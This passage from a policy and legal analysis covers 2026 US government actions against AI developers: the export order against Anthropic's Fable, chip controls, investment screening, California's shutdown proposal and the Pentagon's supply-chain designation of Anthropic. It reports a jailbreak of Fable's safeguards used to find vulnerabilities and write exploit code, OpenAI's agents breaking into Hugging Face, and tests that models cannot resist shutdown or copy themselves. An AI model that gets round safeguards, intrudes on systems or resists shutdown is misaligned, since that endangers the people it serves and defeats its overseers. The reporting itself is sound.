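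The essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a machine converts it into object code, which a computer runs. An expert can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code. Yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of reconstruction has not been enough to trigger the rule in the past. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reverse-engineering a large program. A court could also decide that a copying method already in wide use should be treated differently. But that would be a new rule, and Lutnick wrote as though it already existed.

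Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that each dangerous answer may itself be technology, since instructions for a cyberattack are information necessary for using an attack tool. This would avoid the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the theory does not fit Lutnick's letter, which required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answer. A more carefully written letter might have a better chance in court.

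The worldwide reach is harder to defend. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence services in certain countries, but Lutnick used it to cut off every foreigner, including those with no link to such services. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis. Commerce could answer that a ban limited to Russians would not stop a Russian officer from opening an account under a Canadian name. That is a reasonable point about enforcement, but it would justify the same treatment for almost any online service.

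Lutnick may also have skipped the interagency and public-notice process that, according to the House members, section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They asked whether Commerce had followed it. Commerce's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, has testified that other agencies need not review is-informed letters, S&P Global reported. His testimony describes how Commerce handles such letters, but it doesn't show that a letter can replace a statutory process.

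Overall, the objections are stronger than the defence, though judges often defer to the government on national security. Commerce also had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests it could publish an entry with technical criteria in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know which models need a licence.

### How serious the flaw was

The events leading to the order began when researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, and says that before the letter came, Anthropic refused a request to act. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a slightly different account from an unnamed official, who told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic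 to act before they issued the order.

Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed no capabilities that other models lack. Amazon's researchers had used it to find software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic ran that test on eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Its first statement on 12 June did not mention this code and described only the discovery of minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

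Anthropic's account of the flaw that Amazon reported is the better supported. Anthropic named the models it had tested, so outsiders could check the results, whereas Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence. Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through the Commerce Department's testing office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Anthropic says that the same office tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported that finding, and the office no longer publishes its assessments.

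The government could still have reasonably feared that a small hole in Fable's safeguards might lead to a larger one. Fable is the same model as Mythos with safeguards added, and Anthropic itself describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a whole range of harmful abilities, though it thought someone probably would eventually. It argued that no company could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to have it recalled. An official who wanted to act on the fear of a universal jailbreak would need a view on how likely it was and how much damage it could do, and Commerce has not published one.

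### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement left customers with a somewhat less useful product.

Lutnick also secured promises about future models. The German broadcaster DW and Spencer Fane both report that his withdrawal letter listed three commitments. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity. The company published more detail, promising officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government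 research.

These promises go further than the June executive order, which leaves pre-release access voluntary. Anthropic might have made some of them anyway. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and days before the letter its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He set no criteria for deciding whether either had happened and offered no hearing or appeal. A company in that position will find it hard to refuse further requests, even those that go beyond what it promised.

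An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, but competitors can read about it and see that they face the same threat. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the complaint relied on a contractual right to use Fable. Legion also argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under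 the Export Control Reform Act, and that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the president's emergency economic powers. The "informational materials" argument faces an extra difficulty because Lutnick had relied on export law, which lacks the same protection.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's analysis of the withdrawal letter is not neutral. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. Anthropic, which was not a party, had the most obvious reason to sue, but it was negotiating with the department it would have sued.

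Commerce has therefore kept its interpretation of the law without having to defend it in court. It could do the same again, because a court needs weeks or months to decide a difficult question about export law, while Commerce can withdraw a letter in a day. The next developer to receive such a letter would have to either obey at once or risk prosecution to find out whether the order was valid.

### Models the letter could not reach

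On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this and two other launches, one by the city government of Rio de Janeiro and one by the Japanese lab Sakana, as responses to Washington. Large models take too long to train for the letter to have prompted their development, so it can have affected only the timing and marketing of the launches. It did affect Sakana's marketing, which advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

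They also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, so it doesn't measure the letter's effect, but it does show that foreign customers who lost Fable had alternatives. If Anthropic's tests were right, those customers could even have used Kimi to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. They could not easily replace models with Mythos-level skills, so Commerce's veto mattered more for those.

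American open models might also escape, because the export regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable. A developer that puts its weights online for anyone to download would have a much stronger claim.

Export law also puts few limits on a developer's own work. Lutnick's letter restricted who could have the two models, but it would have allowed Anthropic to keep training them and let its American employees use them. Cutting off foreign customers would have done little if the danger had come from a model's behaviour inside the company, as it did in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

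### California's proposal for emergency shutdowns

On 16 November 2026 California's government published a plan that would let state officials order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that the order would take effect immediately and that the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

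The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut down their models. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reported that the measures could include stopping a training run or disabling AI agents. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

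Under this plan, Commerce's June order would probably have failed. A jailbreak that exposed minor vulnerabilities is far from compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and blocking one technique would have been less restrictive than withdrawing the model. Whether that counts in the plan's favour depends on how much one trusts officials to act early. A high standard of proof protects companies from arbitrary orders, but evidence of a catastrophe may become compelling only when little time is left to prevent it. The plan has the same difficulty with open models, and the state's report concedes that a model already running on independent servers elsewhere would be hard to disable.

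California cannot issue such an order today. The legislature would first have to pass a statute, and members could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them on it. Any law would also have to survive the Trump administration's campaign to override state AI regulation.

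## Restricting chips, data centres and investment

To train a frontier model, a company needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, and investors who will pay for both. A government that can withhold any of these can constrain a developer without regulating its models directly. The United States has gone furthest in restricting chips, but its rules mostly affect Chinese developers. An American company can buy as many chips as it can afford for a domestic data centre without telling export officials what it plans to train on them.

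### How chip controls work

The Commerce Department controls chips mainly by performance. Anyone who wants to send a sufficiently powerful chip to China or certain other countries needs a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists the limits that Commerce set in October 2023. The most important is a *total processing performance*, or TPP, of 4,800. To find a chip's TPP, take the trillions of operations it can do each second and multiply by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

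990 × 16 = 15,840

That is more than three times the limit. Some weaker chips need a licence too, depending on their *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could get around the rules by combining many small chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs a licence if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of 1,600 does if its density is at least 3.2.

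Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers. Its TPP of about 2,370 and density of about 2.9 were just under both limits. It also had very fast memory, which the limits did not cover and which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

An exporter's chances of getting a licence depend on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way. Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025) reports that Commerce denied only 2% of the 37,943 applications it received for exports of all kinds in fiscal year 2023, and took 38 days on average. By August 2025 thousands of applications were waiting, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Exporters cannot ship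 while they wait for an answer. The report's sources blamed turmoil at the export bureau, so the delay was probably not a deliberate policy.

Commerce also controls exports by customer. Once it puts a company on its *Entity List*, suppliers generally need a licence to send that company anything the export rules cover, including items far less powerful than an AI chip. In December 2024 Commerce added more than 140 names at once, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. A month later it added Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, which still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

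Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but they are still subject to American law under the *foreign direct product* rules, which cover certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology or equipment.

### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when Commerce restricted exports of advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes. The original rule covered only powerful chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. Commerce closed that gap a year later with the limits described above, and Nvidia responded by introducing the H20.

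In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control where companies worldwide built AI data centres. Its *diffusion rule* would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists them. Companies could ship freely to 18 allies and partners, and many other countries would each get a quota. An American cloud company could get a general authorisation to build abroad if it kept at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and kept to a 7% limit on placing them elsewhere.

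This rule would have given the government its strongest hold over the overseas plans of American AI companies, but it never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove it, including its control on model weights, until November 2026.

In April 2025, the US Commerce Department stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China by telling both companies that they now needed licences.

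Commerce later told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, and AMD expected to lose about $800 million. In July the administration reversed itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*.

In return for letting Nvidia and AMD sell these chips in China, the administration got them to agree in August 2025 to give the government 15% of the revenue. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration of any application for a license". A former export official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) called the legal authority "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside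 the licensing process. Neither company had much reason to sue, because the deal reopened its Chinese market.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales to China of the H200, then Nvidia's second-most powerful chip, for a 25% fee (Reuters, carried in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, 2025). The chips have to pass through US territory so that the government can legally collect its share, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a charge on goods entering the country is easier to defend than a licence fee.

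Commerce turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later, without asking for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided their memory was also below a speed limit. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at roughly 36,000, do not. The exporter must also show that:

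- its sales of the chip to China will not exceed half of its sales to American customers;
- no American customer will have to wait longer because of them;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Between April and December 2025, the same administration stopped Nvidia's chip sales to China, restarted them and extended them to a much better chip. It had strong control over Nvidia throughout, but its policy changed too often for a Chinese developer or an American competitor to plan even a year ahead.

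### Licences that moved few chips

Congress and the public learned how Commerce was using the new rule when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released its licensing records on 19 November 2026. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers, and Commerce approved 879,868 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approved chips are enough for almost nine clusters of 100,000, each of which could reach Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month.

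Tencent could buy 150,000 AI chips and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and firms on that list accounted for over 30% of the total approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risk. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

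None of these chips had shipped by May. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 each. But in November roughly 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to HeadTopics' *About 600,000 Nvidia H200 AI chips stored in Hong Kong*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. So for most of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep this chip out of China.

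### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can train on chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia and sending its data over the internet. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was already a top customer of several clouds, including Oracle's and Google's.

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department acted to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Its interim rule requires a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres are counted together, and that centres already providing this much must get a licence within 90 days. The rule also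 covers access by companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

News reports convert the limit into different numbers of chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750 H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both are right, because a Blackwell chip has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100.

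A developer limited to 750 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit rules out training on the largest scale. The developer could still train useful models. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 750 chips could supply in five months.

The rule avoids the legal weakness in Commerce's letter to Anthropic. The department did not have to claim that using a computer remotely is an export, because the rule regulates the shipment of chips to the data centre. Commerce also acted while the Remote Access Security Act was still pending. Enforcement is harder. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule even covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. To detect that, a chip supplier has to find out what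 its customer's customers are doing. If a data centre can't or won't provide the information, Commerce will presume that the supplier knew.

The politics had also changed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned four days earlier over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. US officials believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the day Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

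### Chip controls in the 2027 defence bill

Everything described so far depends on rules that Commerce can rewrite, but Congress may soon write some of them into statute. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill requiring licences for certain chips, despite White House opposition (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put a version of it, the AI Overwatch Act, into the annual defence bill along with two other measures. The final text was still unpublished and neither chamber had passed it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

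The Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported advanced chips, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. Together they would limit the president's freedom to loosen the controls, as he did for the H200.

Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking chips was untested and perhaps infeasible. But days before the leaders reached agreement, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud customers to install its tracking software. When companies expect a law to require something, they often find they can do it despite their earlier doubts.

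### Which developers the controls bind

Chip controls restrict Chinese developers most, but they also affect where American companies can build data centres abroad. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report each month what they shipped, how much and to whom. A separate licence requirement covers chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. An American developer that wants a large data centre in the Gulf may therefore need the US government's agreement, and officials can ask for something in return.

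Most frontier training takes place in the United States, where the chip rules would give officials no way to stop an American company's next training run, even if they thought it was dangerous. An American developer needs no export licence to use chips at home. The January rule even protects its supply, since Nvidia may not delay American orders to fill Chinese ones. The monthly reports to Commerce don't cover what anyone is training.

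### Whether the controls slowed China

Chinese developers want more American chips than they can get. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules. American controls explain only part of this scarcity, because Beijing also limits imports.

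DeepSeek's experience is better evidence, because it tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Most observers think Chinese labs still train their best models on Nvidia hardware. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has argued that Huawei's apparent progress came from chips it obtained illegally through shell companies, as The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reported. He also compared an expected 200,000 Huawei chips in 2025 with the 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy. This exaggerates the gap because the Huawei figure covers one chip model and assumes no growth in production, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) shows.

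Yet Chinese models caught up a good deal during the same years. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 compared models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. The best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher in February 2025. Chat preferences are a narrow measure, and these figures are old. More recently, in Anthropic's own tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report on Fable.

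The controls may also have helped China's chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* relays the argument that they encourage Chinese firms to replace American technology, which Beijing already wanted. The equipment controls also had large gaps. Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2024, partly because Japanese and Dutch rules differed from American ones, according to Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn*.

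A narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, since Chinese developers might have caught up faster without them. Developers that follow others can also copy their methods and distil their models, which takes far less computing power than being the first to reach a capability. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023. The controls have probably made Chinese developers slower and certainly made their computing more expensive, but they have not kept those developers far behind.

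### Electricity and building sites

American officials have more direct control over a domestic developer's electricity than over its chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that a server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 of these chips needs around 125 megawatts before cooling. Few sites have that much spare power, so a developer usually needs a new grid connection.

In most of the United States, state and local authorities decide whether a data centre gets a grid connection and whether to grant its zoning and building permits. A 2025 Texas law sets special standards for new customers that need 75 megawatts or more, and lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals. A pause like this can delay a new cluster however much money the developer has, and the state can impose one without making a finding about any AI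 model.

Pausing new grid connections for data centres is a poor way to control AI, because grid officials assess how much power a site will draw and have neither the expertise nor the mandate to judge what runs there. A pause also doesn't affect clusters that are already running. A developer can look for a site in another state or build its own power plant, though either may delay it by months.

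### Screening foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so only if the stake would give the investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee's powers come from the Defense Production Act, but unlike the reporting power that Biden used, they do not expire.

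CFIUS has 45 days for a review and usually another 45 if it opens an investigation. It can approve a deal on conditions, for example that the investor never sees the company's source code. Only the president can formally block a deal or order an investor to sell, but companies often abandon the deal before the president acts. Courts cannot review the merits of the president's decision, but they can require a fair procedure. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell several wind farms, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic had no chance to do either before it had to switch off Fable.

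In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the committee had made a venture fund backed by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian start-up that designed AI chips and had Sam Altman as an early investor. The fund had invested the year before, so a developer cannot assume that a foreign investor will be allowed to keep its stake once the deal has closed.

The United States also screens outbound investment. Since 2 January 2025 a Treasury rule has barred Americans from some investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and required them to report others. For AI, the rule depends partly on training computation. It prohibits investment in a company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and generally requires a report above 10^23. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24, so on this test alone an American could have invested in DeepSeek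 and reported the deal to the Treasury afterwards.

The rule originally rested on an executive order. Congress gave it a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of that year's defence bill. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) says the law adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems, extends the rule to countries such as Russia and Iran, and gives the government 450 days to carry it out. That puts the deadline in March 2027.

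Neither kind of screening applies to an American developer that raises its money from American investors and spends it in the United States. Such a company has no foreign deal to submit, and CFIUS cannot open a case merely because it is worried about a model. If a foreign fund wants to invest, any conditions CFIUS imposes must address the risks created by that investment. A developer that dislikes the conditions can refuse the money and continue its research if it can raise the same amount elsewhere.

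## Setting terms through military contracts and security clearances

When a government buys a developer's models, it can ask for terms that it would need a statute to impose as a regulator. If the developer refuses, the government can buy elsewhere, and it may be able to stop its other suppliers from using the developer's products. In 2026 the Pentagon tried all of this with Anthropic. Anthropic sued, so unlike the June export order, this use of government power has produced court rulings.

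### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding on the attack. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

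In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause the company has no say over lawful uses, and government lawyers first decide which uses are lawful. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

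The Pentagon's worry was reasonable. As the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues, a supplier that can withhold or limit a critical technology may endanger an operation even if it never intends sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to make that call during a battle. But the department could have removed the risk by buying a different model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

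Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defence systems, and would stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

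Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

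### A day's revenue

Losing the agreement could hardly hurt Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. For the third quarter alone it was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which cites Bloomberg:

$16.8 billion ÷ 92 days = about $183 million a day

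So the whole two-year agreement was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue, though it was worth more relative to revenue in July 2025, when the company was much smaller. All of Anthropic's contracts with government agencies now bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

The ban on contractors threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told the court that, in full force, the government's measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the department, and would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the agreement. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, and nobody can check it because a judge blocked the measures within a month. But the early signs supported it. More than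 a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

Hegseth's post could have done even more damage through Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon sells cloud computing to the military and rents servers to Anthropic. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Taken literally, the post would have forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If every cloud company with a military contract had to make that choice, the Pentagon could come close to shutting a developer down.

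No law gave Hegseth that power, and the government's lawyers later conceded this. But they refused to agree to an injunction against that part of his post. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, reasoned that the Pentagon could still enforce it by quietly ceasing to hire companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, because it has wide freedom to choose its contractors.

### Two statutes with different definitions

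On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes. Congress wrote the older one in 2010 because it feared foreign suppliers would insert malicious code into military systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
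| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Under both, the secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 covers only systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. It does not let the secretary ban a supplier from other agencies or forbid defence contractors from dealing with it in their other business.

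The ban under section 4713 also covers contractors. A standard clause in federal contracts forbids them to use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review raises the question of whether that includes an accounting or personnel tool that runs on Claude and serves the whole company. Since nobody knows, some contractors may remove Claude everywhere. Anthropic could then lose business that the government has no legal power to forbid.

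### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against the government on nearly every claim on 27 August.

Lin held first that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for what officials did, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same without them. Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael wrote in his four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which officials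 would not have been seeking if they truly feared that the company would sabotage their weapons.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it gave the company no notice of its concerns and no chance to answer them. Anthropic could have corrected Michael's memo, which warned that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off the copy that the military runs. That copy changes only when a new version replaces it, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. In court the government gave up this part of its case and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future model.

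In Lin's view, Hegseth had also exceeded the statute. Section 3252 is about covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Even this victory did not force the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and Lin's March order had expressly left it free to switch to another company.

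### The appeals court and the meaning of "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

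On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude in the ordinary sense of the word, because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and this training shapes how the product works. Anthropic's motive did not matter. Because the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

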